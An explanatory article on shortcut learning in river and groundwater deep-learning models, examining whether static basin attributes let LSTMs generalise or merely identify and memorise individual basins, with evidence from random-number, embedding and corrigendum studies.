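# Shortcut learning through basin identifiers: when static attributes let a model memorise instead of generalise

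## What are static attributes for, and what would it mean to use them as a shortcut?

Machine-learning models often make predictions for hundreds or thousands of similar units at once, such as river basins, groundwater wells or hospital patients. Such a model usually takes some inputs that change over time, like the daily weather over a basin, and others that stay fixed, like the basin's area, average slope or soil depth. The fixed inputs are called static attributes, and they allow one model to treat different units differently.

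A model can use static attributes in two ways. It can learn how slope or soil depth affects rivers in general, which is knowledge that carries over to rivers outside its training data. It can also use the attributes to identify a particular river and recall what it memorised about it, which doesn't help with any other river. This second use is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model does well on the usual test by a method that fails under other conditions that matter. Rivers are the main case here because hydrologists have run the most direct experiments on the problem.

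### One model for many basins

A river basin, or catchment, is the area of land that drains to one point on a river. The prediction task is to estimate how much water passes that point each day, given the weather over the basin. *AIFL* (2026), an article for general readers from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), explains that flood warnings and reservoir management depend on such estimates.

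A river's flow depends on past weather as well as today's rain. Snow that fell in January may reach the river in May, and soaked ground sheds more rain than dry ground does. Models therefore take in a long run of past weather. In *Towards learning universal, regional, and local hydrological behaviors via machine learning*, Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019) gave their network 270 days of rainfall, temperature, sunlight and humidity data for each day of flow it had to predict. The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which carries an internal state forward from one day to the next. That state can serve roughly the same role as snowpack and soil moisture in a real basin.

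Before neural networks, hydrologists got their best results by fitting a model to one basin at a time. They tuned a traditional model's parameters until its output matched that basin's flow record, and accuracy dropped when they had to tune for many basins together. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024) found the opposite for LSTMs in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*. They compared LSTMs trained separately on each of 531 US basins with "regional" LSTMs trained on all 531 together. The regional models were more accurate overall, though not in every basin, and their median accuracy kept rising as basins were added to the training set, all the way to 531.

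Floods account for part of the gain. The largest flow this kind of LSTM can output depends on the weights in its final layer, which a single-basin model learns from one basin's record alone. In the test period, more than 6,000 observed flows exceeded the maximum output of the single-basin model for their river, compared with only 10 for the regional model.

Pooling basins creates a problem because the same weather can produce different flows in different basins. Suppose 40 mm of rain falls on two basins after the same few months of weather. One is steep, with thin soil over rock, and its river rises within hours. The other is flat and sandy, and releases the water over several weeks. A model that receives only weather data must predict the same flow for both, which will be some compromise between the two responses. Static attributes are the usual way to give a regional model the information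 it needs to tell the basins apart.

### The attributes in CAMELS-US

Most experiments on this question use one public dataset, CAMELS-US. In *The CAMELS data set*, Addor, Newman and colleagues (2017) compiled attributes for 671 basins in the contiguous United States that already had daily records of weather and streamflow. Human activity has had little effect on these basins, so the flow mostly reflects weather and landscape. They range from 4 to about 25,000 square kilometres. Benchmark studies usually use only 531 of them, leaving out those larger than 2,000 square kilometres and those whose calculated area varies by more than 10% between methods.

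Addor and colleagues sorted the attributes into six classes: topography, climate, streamflow, land cover, soil and geology. Streamflow attributes, such as average flow, can't be used for a river without a gauge because they are calculated from measured flow. In 2019, Kratzert and colleagues chose 27 attributes from the other five classes, and later studies have largely kept to their list.

| Class | Number among the 27 | An example |
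|---|---|---|
| Climate | 9 | Aridity: the water that could evaporate in an average year, divided by the precipitation that falls |
| Terrain | 3 | Mean slope, in metres of height per kilometre |
| Vegetation | 5 | The fraction of the basin under forest |
| Soil | 8 | The fraction of sand in the soil |
| Geology | 2 | The fraction of the basin on carbonate rock, such as limestone |

Hydrologists have good reason to expect these numbers to help. The snow fraction is the share of precipitation that falls on days below 0 °C, and it is highest in the Rocky, Cascade and Sierra Nevada mountains. Where it is high, a winter storm adds to the snowpack and the river hardly responds until spring, whereas the same storm in Georgia reaches the river within days. Where aridity is well above 1, the air could take up more water than falls as precipitation, and much of the rain never reaches the river.

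The attributes are also fairly crude. Each is a single value for a whole basin, usually an average, and Addor and colleagues warn that such averages mean less as basins get larger. Each also stays fixed throughout the record, even if forest grows or burns. Operational systems often add many more attributes. Google's current flood model takes 92, including population density and gross domestic product.

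### Scores, and two kinds of test

Hydrologists usually grade a prediction by its Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE, which compares the model's errors with the natural ups and downs of the river:

NSE = 1 − (sum of (observed − predicted)²) / (sum of (observed − mean observed)²)

Suppose a river flows at 1, 2, 3 and 6 mm on four days (hydrologists often express flow as a depth of water spread over the basin). The mean is 3, and the squared distances from it are 4, 1, 0 and 9, which add up to 14. A model that predicts 1, 3, 3 and 5 has squared errors of 0, 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 2, so its NSE is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. A perfect model scores 1. A model that predicts the mean, 3, every day scores 0, and one that predicts 4 every day scores about −0.29 because it does worse than the mean.

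NSE has no lower limit, so a few bad basins can pull the mean across many basins far down. Studies therefore tend to calculate NSE for each basin and report the median. The median and mean can differ widely, as with ECMWF's global model AIFL, which has a median NSE of 0.53 and a mean of −3.26 on the same set of rivers.

A score also depends on which rivers the researchers held back from training. Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz, in *Are Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Entity Aware?* (2025), ran both of the usual tests on the 531 basins. In a seen-unit test, they train the model on every basin with data from 1999 to 2008 and test it on the same basins with data from 1989 to 1999, so only the dates are new. In an unseen-unit test, they split the basins into five groups, train on four and predict the fifth, and repeat this until they have predicted every group. The dates and the rivers are then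 both new. The literature calls the seen-unit test "in-sample" or "gauged" and the unseen-unit test "out-of-sample" or "ungauged". The term "in-sample" can mislead readers from other fields, who may take it to mean a test on the training data.

The unseen-unit test matters because only a few per cent of the world's river basins have a gauge, and poorer countries tend to have fewer gauges. Many of the places that most need forecasts have no record to train on, and operational systems already issue forecasts there. Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally* describes close to 250,000 forecast points in 150 countries. Some are "virtual gauges", where Google either had no data to check the forecasts against or found them not accurate enough.

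*Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira et al., 2026) reports that version 2 of Google's system had a median NSE of 0.83 for same-day predictions on rivers that contributed training data. Withholding a river's own flow record lowered its score by 0.12 at the median. Any model can be expected to do somewhat worse without local data, so the drop alone does not show that the network was using static attributes to identify individual rivers.

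Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026), in *AIFL*, trained an LSTM on 18,588 basins around the world, using five weather variables and 203 static attributes. An earlier blog post, *Towards an ML-based Earth System Model* (Taccari, 2025), had described it as a model for predicting streamflow "including in ungauged basins". However, the main evaluation in 2026 doesn't test the model on new basins, because it covers 2,003 rivers that were all in the training set, over the years 2021 to 2024. Rivers were not held back for this evaluation because many gauge records in the collection stop before 2020, and holding back some of the remaining rivers would have left too few for a representative test. Taccari and colleagues call prediction in ungauged basins "a critical challenge" and say that their study is about rivers with gauges.

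Taccari and colleagues did compare a network with 1,024 internal units and one with 256 on 50 basins held out of training. The larger network did slightly better on familiar rivers and seemed to do slightly better on the new ones, but 50 basins were too few to be sure. They kept the larger network, and acknowledge that its advantage may come from "a higher capacity for memorizing basin-specific characteristics". We can't tell whether they are right from a median NSE of 0.53 on familiar rivers.

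### Evidence or label

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but fails on new examples of the same kind. A model that relies on a shortcut also does well on those new examples, and fails only when the test data differ systematically from the training data.

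In their simplest demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scored well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. Either position or shape was enough to classify every training picture, so the network could not have learned from them that shape was the intended answer.

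A medical case they cite is closer to the problem with rivers. A network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals, but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image. By combining this with how common pneumonia was at that hospital, it could predict reasonably well while learning little about what pneumonia looks like.

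A static attribute can serve a river model in a similar way. An imaginary basin might have a mean slope of 90 metres per kilometre and a snow fraction of 0.62. The model may use these values as evidence of how the basin behaves. It has learned from hundreds of basins that snowy basins have high flows in spring and steep ones respond quickly, and it adjusts its prediction accordingly. For a new basin with a slope of 85 and a snow fraction of 0.58, it would predict something similar and probably be about right.

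Alternatively, the model may use the values as a label. Only one basin in the training set has the combination of 90 and 0.62, and the model has stored how that basin responds to rain. A basin code would work just as well, because the model doesn't use the physical meaning of the numbers. It has stored nothing for a new basin with 85 and 0.58, so its prediction there is more or less arbitrary. The label still works in a seen-unit test, because the model was trained on every basin in the test. A network may also combine the two, using the values as evidence for some attributes or groups of basins and as labels for others.

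Whether the label counts as a shortcut depends on what the model is for. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that which solution counts as the intended one depends on who is judging. An agency that forecasts only at its own long-established gauges may not mind if the model has memorised them, at least while the basins stay the same. Memorisation is a serious fault in a model meant for rivers without gauges. It is also a fault in a model meant to predict how deforestation would change a river, because a memorised response does not change with the landscape.

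Hydrologists call models that receive static attributes "entity-aware", where an entity is a single unit such as a basin. Kratzert and colleagues introduced the term to hydrology in 2019 for a modified LSTM in which the attributes control which parts of the network are active for a given basin. Because the attributes could act as labels, they wanted to check that the model was not simply "remembering" each basin. Their modified network fell out of use because a standard LSTM did slightly better, but hydrologists kept the term. According to Heudorfer and colleagues, hydrologists now implicitly treat any deep-learning model with static inputs as entity-aware, and expect it to tell basins apart in a physically meaningful way.

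That expectation depends on the model using attributes as evidence. In its broader sense, the term covers any model that can give distinguishable predictions for different entities, including one that had memorised 531 labels. Heudorfer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was still little proof that these models generalise from their static attributes, and asked whether the attributes serve mostly as "unique identifiers" for rivers the model was trained on.

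## How can a handful of fixed numbers let a network memorise each basin?

An LSTM with 27 static attributes receives the same 27 numbers for a basin on every day of its record. Those numbers shift the network's internal settings by a fixed amount for that basin. Training can fit the data by tuning these shifts to follow a general rule that uses the attributes as evidence, or to work as a lookup table that uses them as labels.

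### What an attribute does inside an LSTM

An LSTM consists of cells, each holding one number that carries over from day to day. Kratzert and colleagues used 256 of them. On day t the network takes a list of inputs, x(t), and its own output from the day before, h(t−1), and calculates four values for every cell:

Input gate: i(t) = σ(W_i x(t) + U_i h(t−1) + b_i)

Forget gate: f(t) = σ(W_f x(t) + U_f h(t−1) + b_f)

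Candidate: g(t) = tanh(W_g x(t) + U_g h(t−1) + b_g)

Output gate: o(t) = σ(W_o x(t) + U_o h(t−1) + b_o)

It then updates the stored number, c(t), and the output:

c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

h(t) = o(t) × tanh(c(t))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh does the same for the range from −1 to 1. The forget gate sets how much of yesterday's stored number the cell keeps, the input gate sets how much of the candidate it adds, and the output gate sets how much of the result it passes on. A final layer combines the 256 outputs into one flow. Training adjusts the matrices W and U and the constants b, called biases, and all basins share them.

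Most river models simply append the attributes, s, to the day's weather, d(t), so that x(t) is one longer list. *EvoBench* (2026), a recent streamflow benchmark, does this with 18 attributes. The matrix W then splits into a part that multiplies the weather and a part that multiplies the attributes, and each gate receives

W_d d(t) + U h(t−1) + b + W_s s

The last term stays the same every day, so it in effect adds to the bias b. *Feature-wise transformations* (2018), an article on ways of feeding side information to a network, makes the general point that appending a vector to the input of a linear layer is equivalent to adding a bias that depends on the vector.

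Suppose one gate has a weight of 0.8 on slope and 0.4 on forest cover. Researchers usually rescale attributes to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and on that scale one basin has a slope of 1.5 and a forest cover of −0.5. Its offset is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 1.0. On a day when the rest of the gate's input adds up to 0, the gate opens to σ(1), or 0.73, in this basin and to σ(0), or 0.5, in a basin with average slope and forest cover.

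With 256 cells and four values per cell, every basin gets 1,024 such offsets. No other basin has the same set unless its attributes are identical. One shared matrix of 1,024 × 27 weights produces all the offsets, so they can't vary independently, and a basin's 27 numbers determine its whole set.

### How an offset can store a basin's behaviour

The clearest case is how fast a basin drains. If a forget gate stays near 0.9, a cell loses about a tenth of its stored number each day, and a storm fades from it within a few weeks. *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?* (Tallec and Ollivier, 2018) shows that for a cell to have a memory of about T days, its forget gate should sit near 1 − 1/T and its input gate near 1/T. Setting the forget gate's bias to log(T − 1) and the input gate's to −log(T − 1) gives these values.

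| Memory (days) | Forget gate | Forget-gate bias | Share of a storm's signal left after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.900 | 2.20 | 35% |
| 20 | 0.950 | 2.94 | 60% |
| 30 | 0.967 | 3.37 | 71% |
| 40 | 0.975 | 3.66 | 78% |

Tallec and Ollivier offer the formula as a rough guide, because the gates also respond to each day's inputs. Heudorfer and colleagues started their forget gates with a bias of 3, which corresponds to a memory of about 21 days. Adding an attribute offset of −0.8 to that bias would shorten the memory to about 10 days, and an offset of +0.66 would lengthen it to about 40.

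In *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning*, Hirschi (2026) proves a version of this for an idealised case, where an LSTM with a single cell and a simplified activation models a system that relaxes steadily towards its input, as a cooling object does. Changing only the forget-gate and input-gate biases can make the LSTM follow a faster or slower system of the same kind to any desired accuracy.

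Hirschi also tried the idea on a network trained to predict the moisture of wildfire fuels that respond to the weather over about 10 hours. To adapt it to fuels that respond over 1, 100 or 1,000 hours, Hirschi added one number to all the forget-gate biases and another to all the input-gate biases. The adapted network was about as accurate as networks adapted by established methods, which change far more of the weights. Hirschi found the two numbers by searching over candidate values, without using attributes. The experiment supports the claim that offsets can set a unit's speed, but it doesn't show whether river models use attributes in this way.

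### A rule and a lookup can fit equally well

Kratzert and colleagues trained on nine years of daily data from 531 basins, or about 1.7 million examples. A network can learn a great deal from these about how flow follows weather, but much less about how a basin's behaviour depends on its attributes. All 3,288 days from a basin have the same attribute vector, so there are only 531 examples of how attributes relate to behaviour.

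The basins also cover very few of the possible attribute combinations. If each of the 27 attributes could only be high or low, there would be about 134 million combinations, and the training set would contain at most 531 of them. The network has about 296,000 adjustable weights, more than 550 per basin.

The network is a function F(weather, s), where s is a basin's vector of static attributes. The training loss adds up the squared differences between F and the observed flow, so it depends on F only at the 531 attribute vectors in the training set. Two networks that give the same outputs at those vectors have the same loss, however much their outputs differ elsewhere. They also get the same score on a seen-unit test, which uses the same 531 vectors with new weather.

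The example below shows the difference using the sand fractions and drainage times of four basins. The last column contains the same drainage times in shuffled order.

| Sand fraction | Drainage time (days) | Shuffled drainage time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 20 |

To predict the unshuffled times, one model learns to multiply the sand fraction by 50. Another learns a lookup table that gives 10 days for sand fractions below 0.3, 20 days from 0.3 to 0.55, 30 days from 0.55 to 0.7, and 40 days above 0.7. Both fit all four basins perfectly.

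A new fifth basin has a sand fraction of 0.5. The rule gives 25 days and the lookup gives 20. If the lookup's middle boundary had been at 0.45 instead of 0.55, it would have given 30, and nothing in the training data favours one boundary over the other. If sand controls drainage as the rule describes, the lookup is only 5 days out, because basins with similar sand fractions have similar drainage times.

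With the shuffled times, a lookup can still fit all four basins perfectly, but the rule no longer holds. The best straight line is flat at 25 days and misses every basin by 5 or 15 days. For the fifth basin, the lookup gives 10 or 40 days, depending on where the boundary happens to be.

An LSTM can build such a lookup from its gates. In the shuffled data, the basin with a sand fraction of 0.4 needs a memory of 10 days. Two cells can each hold that memory, with the first cell's output gate opening when the sand fraction is above 0.3 and the second's when it is above 0.5. A weight of 100 on sand is enough to make the gates act almost like switches. The final layer adds the first cell's output and subtracts the second's. Both gates are shut in the 0.2 basin, and both are open in the 0.6 and 0.8 basins, where the outputs cancel, so only the 0.4 basin gets the 10-day memory.

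This example is hand-built, and a trained network would probably spread each basin's response over many cells. With 256 cells and 531 basins, it couldn't give each basin its own cell and would have to store most responses as mixtures of shared cells.

In the example, a straight line couldn't fit the shuffled data, but a linear formula with more attributes could. With three attributes and a constant, the formula has four adjustable numbers, so it can normally fit any four drainage times exactly. With 27 attributes, it can normally fit any 28. A formula that looks like a simple rule can therefore act as a lookup table when there are few basins per attribute. The network needs its nonlinear gates to match arbitrary values in all 531 basins.

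This makes the benefit of attributes on familiar rivers harder to interpret. When Kratzert and colleagues tested a single LSTM on basins it had seen in training, adding attributes raised its median NSE from 0.59 to 0.73. They concluded that the attributes contain information that helps to distinguish how different basins respond. That is true whether the network generalises from the attributes or only uses them to look up each basin, and lookup alone could have produced the gain.

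### Why random numbers make good labels

A lookup needs labels that are easy to tell apart, and long lists of random numbers are very good for this. Cosine similarity is a common measure of how alike two lists are. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose each basin gets K random numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, so that every direction is equally likely. If we scale two of these lists to length 1 and rotate the axes so that the first list lies along the first axis, their cosine similarity is the first coordinate of the second list. The squares of the second list's K coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/K. The similarity therefore averages 0 and has a typical size of 1/√K.

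Basin labels become more distinct as the number of values per basin, K, increases. The typical size of the cosine similarity between two random labels is 0.71 for K = 2, 0.19 for K = 27 and 0.1 for K = 100. With two numbers per basin, the labels of neighbouring basins among the 531 would point in directions less than one degree apart on average, and a gate would need very large weights to separate them. With 27 numbers, the closest of the other 530 labels would typically have a similarity of only about 0.55 to a given basin's label. A gate with weights pointing along that basin's label and a threshold of about 0.75 would respond to that basin and usually to no other.

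Real attributes are less well spread than random numbers. Any two of the sand, silt and clay fractions nearly determine the third, and neighbouring basins often share a climate. Basins with similar attributes may be harder for a network to separate, and it will tend to treat them alike, which helps if they respond alike. Several research groups have tried random numbers in place of real attributes because random numbers identify basins more cleanly but carry no information about which basins are similar.

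### Why a label can be enough on a familiar river

Heudorfer and colleagues argued in 2025 that on basins in the training set, attributes add little or nothing to what the weather and flow records already contain. A long record of rain and flow at one river already shows how that river turns rain into flow, though knowing that the basin is steep or has thin soil may help a hydrologist explain why it responds that way.

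They base this on the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing data can't add information about its source. The theorem isn't enough by itself, because slope and soil depth aren't calculated from the flow record. The argument also assumes that the records contain enough information to determine the basin's response. In *Better data or better architecture?* (2026), Heudorfer, Gupta and colleagues made this assumption explicit, drawing on a 2007 paper by Willems. Input and output data together contain everything needed to infer how one becomes the other, provided that the model can represent the complete relation between them. Heudorfer, Gupta and colleagues assume that today's deep-learning models can.

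When the network makes a prediction, it receives weather and attributes but no past flow. What it learned from a basin's flow record is stored in its weights, mixed with what it learned from 530 other basins. To use what it learned from that basin, it needs an input that identifies the basin. Any unique label will do, even ten yes-or-no digits, which allow 1,024 codes, more than enough for 531 basins.

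If a river has no flow record, the network has learned nothing about it that a label could help it recall. Only information about the landscape could substitute for the missing record, and according to Heudorfer and colleagues, this is where attributes have real value. On rivers the network was trained on, a label is enough, which is why random numbers can replace the attributes there.

The argument is convincing for a long and varied record, but weaker for a short one. Nine years may not include a severe drought, or a flood as large as the next one. Heudorfer and colleagues limit their claim to the range of behaviour the data cover. Outside that range, the records of similar basins may help, and attributes can indicate which basins are similar, so they could be useful as evidence even for some rivers in the training set. The argument also concerns only what information is available. A network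 may still learn a general rule when a label would have been enough.

### Which solution does training prefer?

If both solutions fit, the outcome depends on which one training reaches more easily. Most research on this question uses synthetic data or images, and a recurring finding is that networks favour simple patterns. In the sand example, a network would then favour the straight line over the lookup, as long as the drainage times do follow a line.

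Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They generated two classes of data from two hidden features and placed each feature along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input. Multiplying a feature by a larger number made it more available but no more predictive.

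When both features indicated the right class 90% of the time, networks relied more on the larger one. When one feature was right only 85% of the time but was 64 times as large as the other, networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would. This bias toward the larger feature was stronger in deeper networks and slight in linear ones.

Hermann and colleagues also used several approximations to derive a formula for a very wide network with one hidden layer. By this formula, a network with ReLUs, a common type of nonlinear unit, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of a × μ, where a is the feature's size and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. This does not happen in a linear network.

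Climate should be highly available in a river model because nine of the 27 attributes describe it, and Hermann and colleagues treat repetition as one way of making a feature larger. The identity of a single basin should be less available because it depends on an exact combination of values. This suggests that a network would learn broad climate rules first, then use basin identity to fit whatever those rules don't explain.

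That is an extrapolation, though, because Hermann and colleagues studied two separate features that compete to predict a class, and ran no experiments with attributes of units. In a river model, by contrast, the rule and the label come from the same numbers. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) also reports that measured availability rose as a shortcut became more closely correlated with the right answer, so the two properties are hard to separate in practice. It adds that the measure could miss a shortcut that the network learned later than another one, and 27 overlapping attributes may well offer several shortcuts.

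Bombari and Mondelli (2023), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, study something closer to random labels. Their inputs have a useful part and a part that is pure noise, such as a picture with a random background. After training, they give the network the noise alone and check whether it returns the right answer for the picture that went with it. For two simplified kinds of network, they prove that the covariance between the output and the right answer is at most about

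γ × √(error on new examples) × √(variance of the answers)

Here γ measures how similar the network's internal representation of the noise alone is to its representation of the whole picture. Memorisation of the noise therefore weakens as the network gets better at new examples, and the paper's experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs were consistent with this.

The proof assumes noise that is independent of the answer, so it doesn't imply that a good river model would ignore a basin's random numbers. Each picture in their theory has its own noise, whereas a basin's random numbers recur on all 3,288 of its training days. The numbers have no hydrological meaning, but within the training set they reliably indicate how the river will respond.

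Memorising can also be the best strategy. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, models a dataset as a mixture of subgroups, a few common and many rare. Some subgroups contribute only one training example. If a learner can't work out the right answer for that example from the rest of the data, it can get it right only by memorising it. This helps if the subgroup turns up again, but the learner can't tell from one example whether it will. It therefore does best to memorise all such examples, including those that turn out to be useless.

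In Feldman's calculation for 50,000 examples from a standard long-tailed distribution, about 17% of the examples appear only once, and a learner that doesn't fit them has an error roughly 7 percentage points above the best possible.

A basin with unusual geology is a bit like one of these examples. In a seen-unit test, every training basin appears again, so storing a basin's response helps even if no other river behaves like it. In an unseen-unit test, none of the training basins appears, and a stored response helps only if the network applies it to a new basin that really is similar.

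Feldman makes a comparable assumption, called coupling, that a prediction for one example tends to carry over to others in its subgroup. Real attributes, unlike random numbers, could provide some coupling, because a new basin with nearly the same climate, slope and soil as a known one gets nearly the same offsets. A network that memorises basins by their real attributes may therefore do passably on some new rivers, like the lookup that was only 5 days out.

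Feldman's theory is about classification, and the paper doesn't test it on attributes of this kind. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can help a network with new combinations of their features. For instance, a river model might combine what it stored about a limestone basin with what it stored about a snowy one.

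Feldman also defines memorisation in a way that carries over to basins. For a training example i, it is

P(right on i, after training with i) − P(right on i, after training without i)

If i is a basin and NSE replaces the probability of being right, this is roughly the gap between the basin's scores on the seen-unit and unseen-unit tests. The definition covers more than the use of attributes as a label. It counts everything the network gains from training on that basin, including a better general rule, and a model with no attributes can also have a gap.

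Heudorfer and colleagues suggested in 2025 that attributes act mostly as identifiers, after comparing how much attributes improved scores on seen and on unseen basins. They did not examine what the network had learned internally, which they considered a much more complicated task.

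## What happens when the attributes are replaced with random numbers?

A river model predicts about as well with random numbers as with real basin attributes, as long as the basin was in its training data. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Regionalization in a Global Hydrologic Deep Learning Model*, found this when they replaced each CAMELS basin's physical descriptors with a vector of random values. The result held for several deep-learning models, and also when training data were sparse.

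Li and colleagues presented random numbers as a useful tool. Physical descriptors are uncertain, and incomplete or missing for some basins, whereas anyone can generate random numbers for any basin. High-dimensional random vectors also improved predictions on the training basins when the real descriptors were uncertain or insufficient. This is consistent with how an LSTM turns a label into offsets. With 27 numbers per basin, the offsets can't vary independently, but with 530 random numbers per basin, the network could give each of 531 basins any offsets.

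The word "regionalization" in the title can mislead, because hydrologists often use it to mean applying what is learned from gauged rivers to ungauged ones, and the test covered only gauged basins. A random vector contains no information about a new river, so there is no reason to expect it to help there.

### Labels that training adjusts

Three years earlier, Shalev, El-Yaniv and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate Hydrologic Modeling Using Less Information*, had replaced each basin's attributes with an embedding, a list of 20 numbers that the network learns. They appended it to each day's weather data, as one would append attributes. Training adjusts these numbers along with the network's weights to reduce the error, so all the information an embedding holds about a basin comes from that basin's weather and flow records.

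They used 528 of the 531 benchmark basins and copied the LSTM set-up of Kratzert and colleagues, whose results supply the first two rows of this table.

| Static inputs | Median NSE | Mean NSE | Basins with NSE of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.39 | 28 |
| 27 attributes | 0.73 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Embedding of 20 numbers | 0.73 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Attributes and embedding | 0.73 | 0.70 | 2 |

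The embedding performed as well as the attributes, and using both together gained almost nothing. Shalev and colleagues suggest that nine years of daily records are enough for the network to learn the information the attributes would have provided. They would expect embeddings to do better than attributes if records were unlimited, because attributes contain measurement errors and omit information found in a flow record, such as the river's average flow. They left open how many observations a basin needs before the network can learn a good embedding for it.

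A random vector stays fixed during training and the network has to adapt to it, whereas an embedding is learned along with the network. If two basins respond alike, training can move their embeddings closer together, so embeddings may end up describing how basins behave. Shalev and colleagues proposed checking this by trying to predict altitude or soil type from the embeddings.

In *Learning to Generate Lumped Hydrological Models* (2023), Yang and Chui trained a network on the weather and flow records of more than 3,000 basins. In this network, a few numbers determine how a basin turns weather into flow. They then used the network to find suitable numbers for over 700 other basins, and the resulting models were generally as good as or better than 36 traditional model structures. A new basin therefore doesn't always require retraining, but finding its numbers still requires a flow record.

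A river without a gauge has no such record, and Shalev and colleagues said their method can't be used there. Heudorfer, Gupta and colleagues (2026) agree. They cite embedding studies by Nolte and colleagues (2024) and Yang and Chui (2024) alongside the random-number studies, and consider both kinds of label sensible alternatives to attributes only on gauged rivers.

Some recent embeddings avoid the problem by leaving out streamflow. *Basin2Vec* (Talha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computes its embeddings from gridded maps of climate and terrain, which also exist for ungauged basins. It reports 3.5 times the median performance of the strongest alternative on unseen basins. If the measure is NSE, this ratio is hard to interpret, because an increase from 0.1 to 0.35 and one from 0.2 to 0.7 would both count as 3.5 times. On basins seen in training, the average gain over other descriptors was at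 most 8.3%, which is consistent with the idea that almost any good label is enough for those basins.

### Random digits for groundwater wells

If a network performs equally well with real attributes and random numbers on basins it was trained on, we still can't tell whether it uses the real attributes as information about the basins or as labels to identify them. Finding out takes at least two more comparisons, one with a model given no attributes and one on sites outside the training data. Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda (2024) ran both in *On the challenges of global entity-aware deep learning models*, using groundwater wells instead of rivers.

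The data were weekly water levels from 108 wells across Germany. The network received the past 52 weeks of rainfall, temperature and humidity, plus a smooth yearly curve fitted to temperature. The researchers trained it on data up to the end of 2007 and tested it on data from 2012 to 2015. They rescaled each well's levels to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the network had to predict the timing and shape of the ups and downs but not how deep the water stood.

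The network processed the weather with an LSTM and the static inputs with a separate layer, then combined the two outputs in later layers. In the usual river model, the attributes enter the LSTM and can shift its gates. In this network, the static inputs couldn't change how the LSTM stored past weather, only what the later layers did with the result.

Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda trained five versions:

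- one with 18 environmental attributes, such as aquifer type, sand content, land cover and distance to the nearest stream
- one with nine time-series features, which are statistics of the well's own past levels, such as the strength of its yearly cycle
- one with 18 random whole numbers from 0 to 9
- one with nine random whole numbers from 0 to 9
- one with weather inputs alone

They trained each version ten times from different random starting weights. For the unseen-unit test, they split the wells into ten groups and predicted each group with a network trained on the other nine.

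The unseen-well scores in the 2024 paper are wrong. Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda (2025) explain in *Corrigendum to “On the challenges of global entity-aware deep learning models”* that a faulty line of code attached static inputs to the wrong wells. This affected only the unseen-well test. The table gives the average NSE over the ten runs, with the original unseen-well scores for comparison.

| Static inputs | Seen wells | Unseen wells, original (2024) | Unseen wells, corrected (2025) |
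|---|---|---|---|
| 18 environmental attributes | 0.821 | 0.675 | 0.711 |
| 18 random digits | 0.822 | 0.677 | 0.687 |
| 9 time-series features | 0.823 | 0.691 | 0.800 |
| 9 random digits | 0.814 | 0.682 | 0.662 |
| None | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.732 |

On seen wells, any set of static inputs improved the score by about 0.08 or 0.09, and whether the inputs were meaningful made almost no difference. The improvement is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The 10% to 90% range was 0.71 to 0.76 for the model without attributes and 0.80 to 0.84 for the one with environmental attributes.

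Random digits are enough because the network only needs to tell 108 wells apart. Nine digits give a billion possible codes, and the chance that any two wells share one is about 1 in 170,000. Without a code, the network learns a response near the wells' average.

The versions with static inputs also scored at least as well as the separate models that an earlier study had fitted to each well, whose scores averaged 0.813. Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda point to differences in set-up, including weather inputs that the single-well models lacked. They largely rule out the common explanation that a pooled model learns from similar units, at least for their wells, because random numbers contain no information about which wells are similar.

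Those differences may well explain the gain, but the argument against pooling isn't conclusive. A network with random codes still shares most of its weights across all the wells. During training, it can also learn from the records that two wells respond alike and store nearly the same response for both, even if their codes are unrelated.

### What the correction changed

The faulty code gave each well the description of some other well, so the real descriptions acted as arbitrary labels. This would explain why all four versions with static inputs originally scored about the same on unseen wells. Attaching the right descriptions raised the score on unseen wells from 0.691 to 0.800 for time-series features, close to their score on seen wells, and from 0.675 to 0.711 for environmental attributes. The two scores for random digits changed by 0.02 or less, one up and one down.

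A tie between real features and random numbers on seen units shows that a label is enough for that test, but the network may still have learned more than a label from the features. On seen wells, time-series features scored barely higher than nine random digits (0.823 against 0.814). On unseen wells the scores were 0.800 and 0.662, so the network had learned something from the time-series features that carried over to other wells.

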